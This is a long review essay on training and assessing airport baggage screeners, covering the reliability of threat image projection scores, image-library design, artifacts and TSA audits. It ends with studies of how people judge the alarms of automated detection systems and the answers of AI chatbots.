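The group that trained on harmless items had the higher d', but it missed 38% of the threats, compared with 26% for the group that trained on threats. When hit and false alarm rates are both lower in one group, as they are here, Sterchi and colleagues advise checking whether the result holds if threats vary more than harmless images. The last column of the table shows this check, calculated from the average hit and false alarm rates. The advantage of training on harmless items alone almost disappears, while the group that trained on both stays ahead. The results therefore make a reasonable case for adding harmless items to training, but not for leaving out threats. Muhl-Richardson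 and colleagues also expect airports to use a combination.

Some harmless items appeared in both training and the test, which could have given an advantage to people who had trained on them. The researchers checked this by comparing bags with at most one repeated item to bags with more. The advantage in d' was no larger for bags with more repeats, so memory for particular items is an unlikely explanation.

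The comparison still gave the new method an advantage. Before the test, people in the threats-only group had never seen an X-ray image of a hair dryer or a phone. The only harmless items they had seen were some empty suitcases with labelled zips and wheels. Ordinary computer-based training includes many harmless bags, so screeners already learn some of what the targetless group learned.

The other experiments tried to improve on this method:

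| Experiment | People | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | Grouping harmless items by meaning (such as "wearables") or by first letter | d' of 1.48 and 1.31, not a significant difference |
| 3 | 50 | Fixed payment or payment by results, with some bags more tightly packed | No effect of payment |
| 4 | 32 | Two days of expanded training or the same time spent judging whole bags | Hit rates of 81% and 74% in ordinary bags, with similar false alarm rates |

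The last experiment is the fairest test, because the comparison group also practised with feedback. In the expanded training, people sorted single items, then groups of three, and then judged whole bags. Their d' was higher than the comparison group's (1.62 against 1.37), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference in hits was significant.

In the third and fourth experiments, people found only 40–44% of the threats in tightly packed bags, whatever their training. Recognising a hairbrush on its own helps little if you can't tell where it ends and the object on top of it begins. This is a serious limit, because overlapping objects are one of the main difficulties at a real checkpoint.

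It is also uncertain how much professional screeners would gain. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues argue that the method suits them because they see harmless items all day, but for the same reason they may already know most of what it teaches. The experiments didn't test bombs inside ordinary electronics, where the benefit could be greatest because a screener who knows exactly what a normal laptop looks like might notice a small change in one.

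### What happens to item types that almost never appear?

A threat can be in the library and still be nearly new to the screener because it appears so rarely. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search X-ray images of bags. Players did very badly on the rarest items.

Detection followed the logarithm of how often an item appeared:

hit rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

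Here b is the number of percentage points that players gain when an item becomes ten times as common. Going from one bag in 10,000 to one in 1,000 should help as much as going from one in 100 to one in 10, even though the first change takes nine extra appearances per 10,000 bags and the second takes 900. The curve fitted well, accounting for about 92% of the variation in detection (adjusted R² = 0.92). It can't apply to extremely rare items, because the logarithm falls toward minus infinity as frequency approaches zero and a hit rate can't be negative.

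The total number of threats can hide how rare each type is. The paper's example is mammography, where about 0.5% of images show cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it. Similarly, at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the TIP software projected threats into 2.9% of bags, but only about 5% of the images in the dual-view library were items other than bombs, guns and knives. If the software chose each image equally often, a screener would see one of these other items in about every 660 bags, and any specific type, such as a gas spray, even less often.

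Players may have missed rare items in the game because they didn't expect them or because they had less practice recognising them, and the game data don't separate these causes. The same ambiguity affects Muhl-Richardson and colleagues' finding that people did worse on the rarer threat categories in three of the four experiments, since those categories were also rarer in training. The distinction matters less for deciding what to project, because showing an item more often provides both practice and a reason to expect it.

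The curve also suggests how to divide up a fixed number of projections. Give each type a weight w, equal to the harm a miss would do multiplied by how likely a real one is to appear. If b is the same for every type, an airport gets the best weighted detection by maximising

w₁ log f₁ + w₂ log f₂ + …

where f is how often each type appears and the total is fixed. The solution is to make each f proportional to its w. A type with three times the weight should appear three times as often, and no type with any weight should drop to zero. This supports giving bombs a large share of the library, but it also means that an airport shouldn't drop an unusual weapon just because it takes up space. It assumes, of course, that screeners behave like people playing a game on their phones.

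### Building and renewing an image library

Almost all the advice from these experiments is based on studies of students, other novices or game players. Only the British observation and the X-Ray Tutor results come from working screeners. The findings on varied categories, training frequency, targetless training and very rare items still need testing on professionals. The danger of learning particular images has better support because it appeared both in the laboratory and, if the British account is right, at work.

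An airport should therefore count the different objects in its library as well as the images. A library with 1,000 images of 250 objects is much less varied than you might expect from its size. Bombs are hardly any harder to recognize when rotated, so it probably makes sense to include more devices and fewer views of each, but knives need more views.

A training library also needs harmless items that look suspicious, such as tangled chargers and dense electronics, so that screeners learn to tell them apart from bombs. Labels should be accurate even when that makes the training harder. Showing every odd-looking charger as harmless would make the set easier to learn from, but it would also teach screeners to clear dangerous ones.

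If an airport replaces a random 10% of its image library each year, an image stays in the library for ten years on average. In that time, a screener at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied would see a particular image only about three times, but would see the same object, from one angle or another, about 14 times. New photographs of old objects would probably do little to stop screeners from becoming familiar with those objects, so the yearly replacements should include new objects.

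Airports could also measure how much familiarity matters by staggering the new images. An airport with 200 images of new objects could add a randomly chosen half of the objects to the library this year and the rest next year, then compare hit rates on the two halves. Because the objects were split at random, the halves should be about equally difficult, and any consistently higher hit rate on the older half would come from screeners having seen those objects before. A screener with 690 projections a year would see about 70 from each half, so a few hundred screeners would produce tens of thousands of responses.

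## Do projection scores show how well a screener finds real threats?

A low TIP hit rate can lead to compulsory retraining or a penalty, so the score should be reliable, meaning the same screener would get roughly the same result if the airport measured again. It should also be valid, meaning it reflects how well the screener finds real threats.

A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose some screeners are good at spotting the flaws that show a bomb image has been projected. They would score well consistently, but that skill wouldn't help them find a real bomb.

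### What reliability measures

Psychologists treat an observed score as the sum of a person's true score and an error that averages out to zero. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

At a reliability of 0.8, 80% of the variance between screeners' scores reflects real differences and 20% is due to chance. In TIP, much of this chance variation comes from the software, which may show one screener a pistol on a folded shirt and another a knife seen edge-on under a laptop.

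Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers split each screener's responses into two halves, calculate a hit rate for each half, and check how closely the halves agree across screeners. This correlation understates the reliability of the whole score, because each half contains only half the responses. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

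r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Buser and colleagues cite textbook standards of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for decisions about individuals.

### The first test of TIP scores

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared screeners' hit rates on even and odd days, separately for cabin and hold baggage.

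| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Length of study | 7 months | 16 months |
| Images | Threats projected into passengers' bags (FTIs) | Whole stored bags, half of them with an IED |
| Correlation, one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation, all months | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The cabin scores were too unreliable for judging individuals. The Spearman-Brown correction, which Hofer and Schwaninger did not apply, raises the seven-month correlation only from 0.33 to 0.50. When they compared successive months instead of even and odd days, the cabin correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The same correction would raise the highest of these to 0.73, so the cabin scores may have been somewhat more reliable than they concluded.

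They suggest two reasons for the gap. Cabin screeners detected nearly all the projected threats, which left little room for differences between screeners. The difficulty of an FTI also depends on the passenger's bag it is projected into, while a stored bag always looks the same.

The studies also differed in how familiar the screeners were with the images, which could matter just as much. The cabin screeners had worked with the same image library for several weeks before the measurements began, but the hold screeners had practised on different images. This may partly explain why the cabin screeners did so well.

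### How many fictional threats does a fair score need?

Twenty years later, Buser and colleagues had much more data on cabin baggage, with 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 screeners at one European airport, collected from July 2015 to June 2019. They paired each screener's consecutive events, randomly split each pair between two halves of the data, and repeated the split 10,000 times. Reliability grew with the number of events almost exactly as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, so an airport can use the formula to work out how many events it needs.

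The table gives the number of events each screener needs for three levels of reliability, and the percentage of screeners who saw too few fictional threats in that half-year to reach each level.

| Period | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Eighth half-year | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

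To see where the averages come from, start with 125 events and a reliability of 0.7. A score based on 214 events is 1.71 times as long, so its reliability is

(1.71 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.71 × 0.7) = 1.197 / 1.497 ≈ 0.80

Getting to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many events as 0.7.

The average screener saw 345 fictional threats per half-year, enough for a reliability of about 0.87 by the same formula, which is good enough for most purposes. But part-time staff saw fewer than the average, and by the eighth half-year more than four in five screeners had seen too few threats to reach the reliability of 0.8 needed for decisions about individuals.

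Scores are much less reliable over shorter periods. At 345 events per half-year, a monthly score would be based on about 57 events and have a reliability of only about 0.5. If the pass mark were 75%, a screener whose true detection rate for fictional threats is 80% would fall below it by chance in about one month in seven, but in only about 1% of half-years. The American TSA applies its pass mark monthly, but the mark is secret, and American screeners may see more or fewer than 57 fictional threats a month.

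### Why did the scores become less reliable?

The number of events needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 in four years, although the measurement error shrank. The average hit rate also rose over this period. It stayed below 90% for the first two and a half years and then approached the ceiling, where screeners' scores differ little.

Reliability can fall even when chance error falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose each screener sees 100 events, and true hit rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Chance adds an error of about 4 points, and the reliability is about 0.7. If everyone then improves, so that true hit rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the error falls to 3 points. But the spread of true hit rates has halved, so the reliability drops to 0.5. Getting back to 0.7 would take about 230 events per screener.

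The hit rate may have risen because screeners became better at their job through experience, training or stricter selection, or because they learned to recognize the images in the library. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. A manager who sees the average climb from 85% to 91% therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the checkpoint has become safer.

If screeners also found more of the real items that testers carried through in covert tests, skill would be a better explanation than familiarity. The airport had covert test results for all four years, but the analysis pooled them and did not separate changes over time from differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues nevertheless write that airports can use TIP to compare performance over time. I think their own doubts about familiarity are a good reason not to, at least without covert tests alongside.

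They recommend replacing more of the library when the average hit rate approaches 90%, starting with the images that nearly everyone detects. That should restore the differences between screeners' scores, but scores from before and after the replacement are not directly comparable, and a drop isn't evidence that anyone's skill has changed. An airport that wants to follow a trend should therefore keep some images unchanged and track scores on those separately.

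### Do screeners with high TIP scores find more real items?

The same airport regularly ran covert tests with guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. Buser and colleagues left out tests with items hidden on the body and compared the result of each remaining test with the screener's TIP hit rate in the half-year before and after it. The paper gives the number of tests as both 1,184 and 1,194, and the number of screeners as both 468 and 474.

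Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests, and those with higher TIP scores did better. According to the results table, a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of finding the item by 1.46. The text gives 1.48, but the table's coefficient of 0.381 works out to 1.46. Starting from 79%, a screener one standard deviation above average would find the item about 85% of the time and one standard deviation below average about 72%, so the first would miss about half as many items as the second.

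This is the best evidence that TIP scores reflect how well screeners find real threats. The link is about as strong as one could hope for, given that test difficulty had a far larger effect. At the model's baseline checkpoint and machine, a screener with an average TIP score would have an 82% chance of finding a gun in the easiest tests and a 35% chance in the hardest. However, the airport's quality control team reviewed each test's difficulty after learning the result. This could exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because people tend to rate a test as harder once they know that somebody failed it.

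Covert tests measure the performance of a whole workforce well, but each screener took only about 2.5 of them in four years, which is far too few to judge individuals. An airport that wants to know which screeners need help has little choice but to use TIP or a computer test.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test scores in one data set and none in another. Schwaninger, who leads the research centre behind X-Ray Tutor, co-wrote both the 2005 and 2025 studies, so it would be good for an outside group to repeat the comparison at a second airport.

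The link also doesn't show which ability the two measures share, because a screener who flags every doubtful bag will do well on both while causing many needless searches. The result therefore supports TIP as a measure of how often screeners catch threats rather than how well they tell threats from harmless items. This distinction may not matter to an airport worried only about missed bombs.

TIP scores overstate how well screeners find real threats. Screeners detected a larger share of fictional threats than of real items in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone with a TIP score of 90% should not be expected to catch 90% of actual threats. An airport can use TIP to compare screeners, but not to estimate their chance of stopping a bomb.

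### How often does a fictional threat look fake?

The high scores may be partly because some projections are visibly artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first interviewed nine screeners. Five had noticed threats in impossible or odd positions. Four said that even a technically perfect image could show a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers had not listed this problem.

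Another 51 screeners then rated 600 TIP images from a European airport, with at least 12 people rating each image. The researchers distinguished two kinds of artifact. In a placement artifact, the threat appears to pass through something solid, such as the heel of a shoe. In an alignment artifact, the threat lies at an odd angle to the objects around it, like a bomb tilted at 45° among neatly packed belongings.

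| Share of images with | Threat among loose items | Threat in a bag | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement artifact | 37% | 3% | 17% |
| Alignment artifact | 25% | 6% | 15% |
| At least one of the two | 45% | 7% | 24% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 56% | 3% | 26% |
| Any of these | 65% | 8% | 34% |

Later papers quote figures from this study that seem to conflict because they count different things. "One in six" is roughly the rate for each kind of artifact, "a quarter" (24%) covers images with at least one of the two, and "a third" also includes unrealistic scenarios. Buser and colleagues use the widest figure when they write that about a third of the images contain artifacts and look unrealistic. The 2022 paper also seems to have swapped two numbers. It puts 58% of the threats on loose items, but the overall rates add up only if the share was a little over 40%.

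The figure was lower, at 14%, when screeners were asked whether the threat looked artificial in general, before they considered specific flaws. This may be closer to what screeners notice at work, because those giving the ratings had received an hour's introduction to artifacts and could press a button to put a red frame around the threat. A screener at the checkpoint has only seconds to look and doesn't know whether the bag contains a threat.

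The ratings could also miss some flaws. Screeners may respond to cues they can't consciously identify, and because they hardly ever see a real bomb, they may not know if a projected one is the wrong colour.

### Do artifacts inflate the scores?

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether these flaws help screeners. Eighty-three screeners who had not taken part in the rating each judged the same 600 images, 150 with a threat and 450 without, and had to click on anything suspicious. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of artifacts from that of viewing angle, overlapping objects and the complexity of the bag.

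Alignment artifacts, such as a tilted object, made threats easier to find, but placement artifacts, such as a bomb that passes through a shoe, made no measurable difference. The proposed explanation is that screeners can notice a tilt before they know what the object is, but can notice that a bomb passes through a shoe only after recognising both, when they have already found the threat.

Alignment artifacts have a small effect on the overall score. Images with an artifact averaged 2.17 points higher on the seven-point rating scale than images without one, and each rating point lowered the miss rate by about 3 percentage points, so an artifact lowered it by about 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had an artifact, so without them the overall miss rate would rise by about 1.1 percentage points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Given the model's statistical uncertainty, the increase could be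 very roughly 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

This estimate depends on the model being right, because nobody added or removed artifacts experimentally. A bomb that stands out for some other reason may be easy to find and also look badly placed to raters. Riz à Porta and colleagues also argue that screeners who relied entirely on alignment artifacts would catch only one threat in six, whereas the actual screeners caught 88%. This shows only that the screeners didn't rely entirely on artifacts, which nobody would expect them to do. The much larger effects of viewing angle and overlap are a better reason to think that artifacts matter little.

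Easy bags distort the scores far more. Someone trying to get a bomb onto an aircraft is unlikely to put it in a tray next to a belt and a wallet. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out low-complexity images, the hit rate was about 10 points lower. That would reduce 88% to about 78%, close to the 79% that Buser and colleagues found in covert tests, although the two figures come from separate studies and the match may be a coincidence.

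Only 6% of images of medium or high complexity contained artifacts, compared with 24% of all images, so TIP software could put more of its threats into fuller bags. Hit rates would fall, which would also reduce the ceiling effect. The software would need to estimate complexity, and formulas for this already exist. Riz à Porta and colleagues would still project some threats onto trays, since screeners might otherwise stop looking at trays carefully and miss a real knife.

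All these findings come from flat X-ray images, and CT scanners may produce other artifacts. But flat images will remain in use in the United States for a long time. At current funding, the TSA does not expect to have CT scanners at every checkpoint until fiscal 2049, according to *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), submitted to Congress by A4A, the trade association of the large American airlines.

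### What a hit-only score hides

The cabin TIP score counts hits but not false alarms. In the 2005 cabin study, Hofer and Schwaninger also estimated how often each screener raised an alarm when there was no projected threat. The estimates ranged from 0% to 19% of bags.

Two screeners who both detect 85% of fictional threats would have identical TIP scores even if one flagged 2% of bags without a fictional threat and the other flagged 19%. Per 1,000 of those bags, the first would cause 20 searches and the second 190. If all those alarms were false, the screeners' sensitivity (d') would be about 3.1 and 1.9, but some alarms are justified, so the true gap in skill is uncertain.

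The screener at 0% is harder to explain. Hit rates in that study were very high and varied little, so this person presumably caught most of the fictional threats while almost never finding anything suspicious in a real bag. The screener may have been exceptionally skilled, or may have learned to recognise the projections themselves. A hit rate can't distinguish between the two, and an airport that ranked its staff by TIP score would put this screener near the top either way.

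In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger recommended that checkpoints record which alarms led to a real prohibited item, but the later data that Buser and colleagues analysed lacked this information.

### What happens when the score has consequences?

An unnecessary search inconveniences the passenger, the people in the queue and the colleague who opens the bag, rather than the screener who requested it. A screener worried about their score therefore has little reason not to request a search when in doubt.

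Extra alarms are useful to an airport up to a point, because people become too reluctant to raise an alarm when threats are rare. But nothing keeps the extra alarms at a sensible level. The pressure to raise them is also strongest for screeners just below the pass mark, who may not be the most reluctant ones. A screener who doesn't know what a detonator looks like can reach the pass mark by flagging more bags, and then never gets the retraining that would have taught them to recognize one.

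Screeners can also raise their scores by focusing on whatever the library contains most of. If the library is mostly bombs, a screener who got better at finding bombs and worse at finding knives could easily score higher overall. Screeners could also exploit any artifact that marks test images, for example by looking for tilted objects if those usually turn out to be tests. The small effect of artifacts suggests that screeners don't do this much, but those in the experiment had nothing at stake in the result.

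None of these studies measured how screeners' behaviour changes when their pay or certification depends on TIP scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. An airport could measure it by recording how often screeners flag ordinary bags in the weeks before and after the scores are due. If that rate rises before the deadline and drops afterwards, screeners are flagging more bags to raise their scores.

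### What auditors found in the United States

The TSA requires every airport to report its TIP results to a national database, but according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), nearly 14% of airports sent none in fiscal 2013, and others may have sent only some of theirs. The TSA had no routine way to check whether airports had reported all their results.

Some results were not uploaded because older X-ray machines could not do it automatically and staff did not always do it by hand. More seriously, the TIP software did not work with some new X-ray machines, so the TSA switched it off on those machines for an extended period, and screeners using them saw no fictional threats.

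No published trial compares screeners with and without TIP. The TSA was carrying out roughly 6,500 covert tests a year while TIP was off on some machines. Comparing the test results from machines with and without TIP could have given at least a rough idea of whether it helps screeners find threats, although the new machines themselves might also have changed how many threats people found.

The covert tests also had problems. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the tests run by local staff. TSA officials suspected that screeners had been recognising the local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't know. If screeners recognise the testers, the results will partly reflect how well they remember faces, which makes the tests a weaker check on projection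 scores.

In October 2016 the TSA issued a new directive and handbook on TIP and began sending its regions monthly lists of airports with missing data. GAO accepted these steps as a solution. GAO had also asked the TSA to look for national trends that could improve training. In July 2017, after analysing several months of data, the TSA replied that TIP was an effective tool for vigilance but could not help design training, because the software inserts threats at random. The TSA said it would use intelligence, covert tests and image interpretation sessions instead, and GAO closed that recommendation too.

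The TSA's reasoning is hard to follow. Its policy sends individuals to remedial training based on a single month's TIP score, which is noisy because images are inserted at random. Yet the agency set aside the national data, where the noise averages out over millions of events and the hit rate for, say, partly covered knives would be very precise.

HSToday describes a later GAO review, for which auditors observed 26 covert tests. It found that the TSA had become better at running the tests, but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked. Covert test results remain secret. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that a recent inspector general's audit, in which investigators tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past American screeners, is classified. Researchers outside the government therefore can't use American data to repeat the European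 comparison of TIP scores and covert tests.

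## Does practice with a machine's mistakes make people better at checking it?

TIP and CBT both prepare screeners to inspect an image without help. But at many checkpoints, an automated explosives detection system analyses the bag and draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. In most countries, a colleague then searches every framed bag. In some, the screener first decides whether the alarm is correct. This reduces the number of searches, but the screener can dismiss a correct alarm, or inspect the image less carefully because the system found nothing.

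### How well do screeners judge a machine's alarms?

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes an experiment in which screeners looked for guns, knives, IEDs and bare explosives. A bare explosive has no detonator, wires or battery, so an attacker would have to add these after the checkpoint. It often looks like a harmless lump of organic material, and even well-trained screeners struggle to recognise it. The researchers simulated three versions of the detection system.

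| Version | Explosives the machine framed | Its false alarm rate | Share of its alarms that were correct | Share of its alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Like machines then in use, but active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed about as many alarms as were correct, but this only helps if they follow the right ones. With the first version, they dismissed most of the false alarms but also about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. They followed correct alarms more often than false ones, so their choices weren't random. But an airport that searched every framed bag would have found more of the bare explosives, though it would also have searched a fifth of the harmless bags.

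The problem is probably worse at a real checkpoint, where explosives are much rarer. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the prevalence p as well as on the machine's hit rate H and false alarm rate F:

share correct = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

CASRA estimates that TIP and covert tests together put simulated explosives into 1–2% of images. At 1%, only about 4% of the first version's alarms would be correct. If screeners still followed alarms in proportion to how often they were right, they would dismiss 24 out of 25 alarms. CASRA therefore recommends that airports tell screeners to send every framed bag for a search where fewer than half of the alarms are correct. It thinks airports could do this without extra staff if the machine frames only about 5% of bags.

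Screeners did much better when the machine missed an IED. They found 79–88% of the IEDs, depending on the version, although the third version framed only 21% of explosives, so they must have found roughly three-quarters or more of the IEDs it did not frame.

### What if the machine points at the wrong object?

An explosives detection system can frame a harmless item in a bag that contains a gun or a knife. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, call this a miscue. They tested 112 professional screeners on 534 images of bags and included 99 of the screeners in the analysis. Of the images, 64 contained an IED, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The system framed 48 of the IEDs and raised 32 false alarms, so its hit rate was 75% and its false alarm rate was 7%.

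The researchers varied where the wrong alarms appeared. One group of screeners saw all 32 on harmless bags, another saw all 32 on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third saw 16 of each.

All three groups found 90–93% of the IEDs. Even if they had caught every IED the machine framed, they would have needed to find at least 60% of the others to reach 90%. The wrong alarms hurt the search for knives more, which the machine wasn't designed to detect. Screeners who saw miscues found about eight percentage points fewer knives than those who saw only ordinary false alarms. Half the knives shown to the miscue group came with a misplaced frame, so if these frames did harm only in the images where they appeared, they lowered detection there by about 16 points.

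Only a quarter of the knives shown to the third group came with a misplaced frame, yet that group found no more knives than the second. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group had learned that a wrong alarm always meant a different threat in the bag. Those screeners were indeed less likely than the other groups to accept a wrong alarm. The third group couldn't use this rule, and neither could a screener at a checkpoint, where most wrong alarms are on harmless bags.

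Everyone in this experiment had first practised with feedback on 66 images, using a machine that made the same kinds of mistake. The machine's miscues still led them to miss knives, so this much practice did not prevent such errors entirely. It may have reduced them, but the experiment had no group without practice for comparison.

### Does experiencing failures work better than a warning?

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) did make such a comparison in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, though not with baggage. They asked 24 engineering students to look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system and excluded one who ignored the instructions. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its conclusions by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

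The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by themselves. In a second session, they trained with the assistant on ten faults. For half of the students, the assistant detected all ten. For the others, it missed two, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had found. Both groups were warned that the assistant could fail.

Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The assistant missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

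| | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the assistant reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the assistant missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

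Practice with missed faults made students check about a third more often and far less likely to overlook the first fault that the assistant missed. The groups were tiny (the percentages correspond to eight of ten students and two of 11), but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The difference had disappeared by the second missed fault, presumably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first. The training taught students this lesson before a fault slipped through, which would matter a great deal in a job where the first missed fault could be a disaster.

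The training did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the assistant was silent. People apparently learn which part of a machine is unreliable and go on trusting the rest. This is sensible if the rest is reliable, but it means trainers need to include every kind of failure they want people to catch.

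More checking also doesn't guarantee that people catch more mistakes. Students who spotted the assistant's wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But about one in five of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training, concluding that simple practice can't overcome complacency, or insufficient checking of a machine. But working with a machine that is nearly always right is very different from practising on its failures. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which is the tendency to let a machine's advice, or its silence, replace one's own judgement. The wrong-diagnosis result fits this conclusion, but the missed faults show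 that it is too sweeping if it means that training can't even reduce such errors.

### Does feedback help people reject an AI's wrong answers?

For someone who reviews an AI's answers, rejecting a wrong answer is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come closest to measuring both. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, students gave a final answer and learned the correct one.

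The fifth conversation was the test. It was about a new question the student was unsure of, and the chatbot always argued against the student's first answer. The chatbot was right for about half of the students. Conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, so students practiced with the chatbot for about five minutes, immediately before the test.

The table shows how often students rejected the chatbot's answer in the test. The paper doesn't report all of these rates, but its totals for each group are enough to calculate or closely estimate the rest.

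| Chatbot's answers during practice | Rejected a wrong answer (hits) | Rejected a right answer (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4% | 6% |
| Right half the time | 29% | 13% |
| Always wrong | About 25% | About 50–60% |

The last figure is the least certain. Students whose chatbot had always been wrong rejected many more of its answers than the first group did, and most of the extra rejections were mistakes. They caught no more wrong answers than the students who had practised with a mixture of right and wrong ones, but rejected far more right answers.

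Each rate comes from only about 15 to 24 students, so the exact values mean little, but the statistical tests are consistent with the same pattern. Compared with the always-wrong group, the mixed group's confidence moved significantly more towards right answers than towards wrong ones. The same comparison for accepted answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). People can learn to ignore a chatbot that is always wrong, but if it is right half the time, they have a reason to judge each argument on its merits, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

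Practice did not make students more accurate overall. In the test, 51% had the right answer before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

### Can feedback make people worse at catching errors?

In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of 420 students received feedback. This time the test used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students rejected that answer.

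| Chatbot's answers during practice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 33% | 62% |
| Always wrong | 79% | 52% |

Feedback on four wrong answers raised the share of students who rejected a fifth wrong answer from 52% to 79%. But the test contained no right answers, so it can't show how much of the increase came from better judgement rather than general distrust. The first experiment suggests that distrust played a large part.

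Feedback on four right answers had the opposite effect, and the chatbot persuaded two-thirds of those students to abandon an answer they had been sure of. Feedback has a similar effect on searchers when targets are rare. Since a good AI system is right most of the time, ordinary feedback at work could make reviewers less likely to catch its occasional errors.

The chatbot's arguments also affected whether students accepted its answers. Other students saw only a one-line message stating the chatbot's answer. After feedback on four wrong messages, 6% of them accepted the fifth. Among students who had a conversation with the chatbot, 21% did.

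People's stated views of an AI's reliability are a poor guide to whether they rely on it. In an experiment without feedback, students rated an always-wrong chatbot as mistaken more often than an always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but accepted its final answers about as often (89% against 90%).

Professionals also follow wrong advice after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Every group started with ten correct suggestions,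 so the study doesn't show how much that start contributed.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests that clinicians train on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. If the students' results apply to clinicians, the training should also include many cases with correct recommendations.

### Can people learn where an AI tends to fail?

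Feedback can improve people's judgement as well as change how much they trust a machine. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people saw pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by an AI, and had to say which was which. Those who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Since every pair contained one AI text, nobody could score higher just by being more suspicious. Several people without feedback were wrong almost every time, apparently because they stuck to a bad rule that feedback would have exposed. But the task tested whether people could recognise AI texts, not whether they could find mistakes in them, and an AI text may contain none.

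Another approach is to describe an AI's weaknesses in advance. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 20 people looked at a set of exam questions and said whether they would use an AI system for each. They then studied descriptions of the system's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again, all within 75 minutes. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the system would fail.

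That is weak evidence of learning, because the study had no untaught group and people might have improved just from seeing the same questions again. In some subjects, people did worse after the lesson. The share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

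It is also easier to teach people to predict an AI's failures than to improve their final answers. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found that they answered the exam questions no more accurately with the AI's help. Someone who rightly distrusts the AI on a chemistry question may still not know enough chemistry to answer it.

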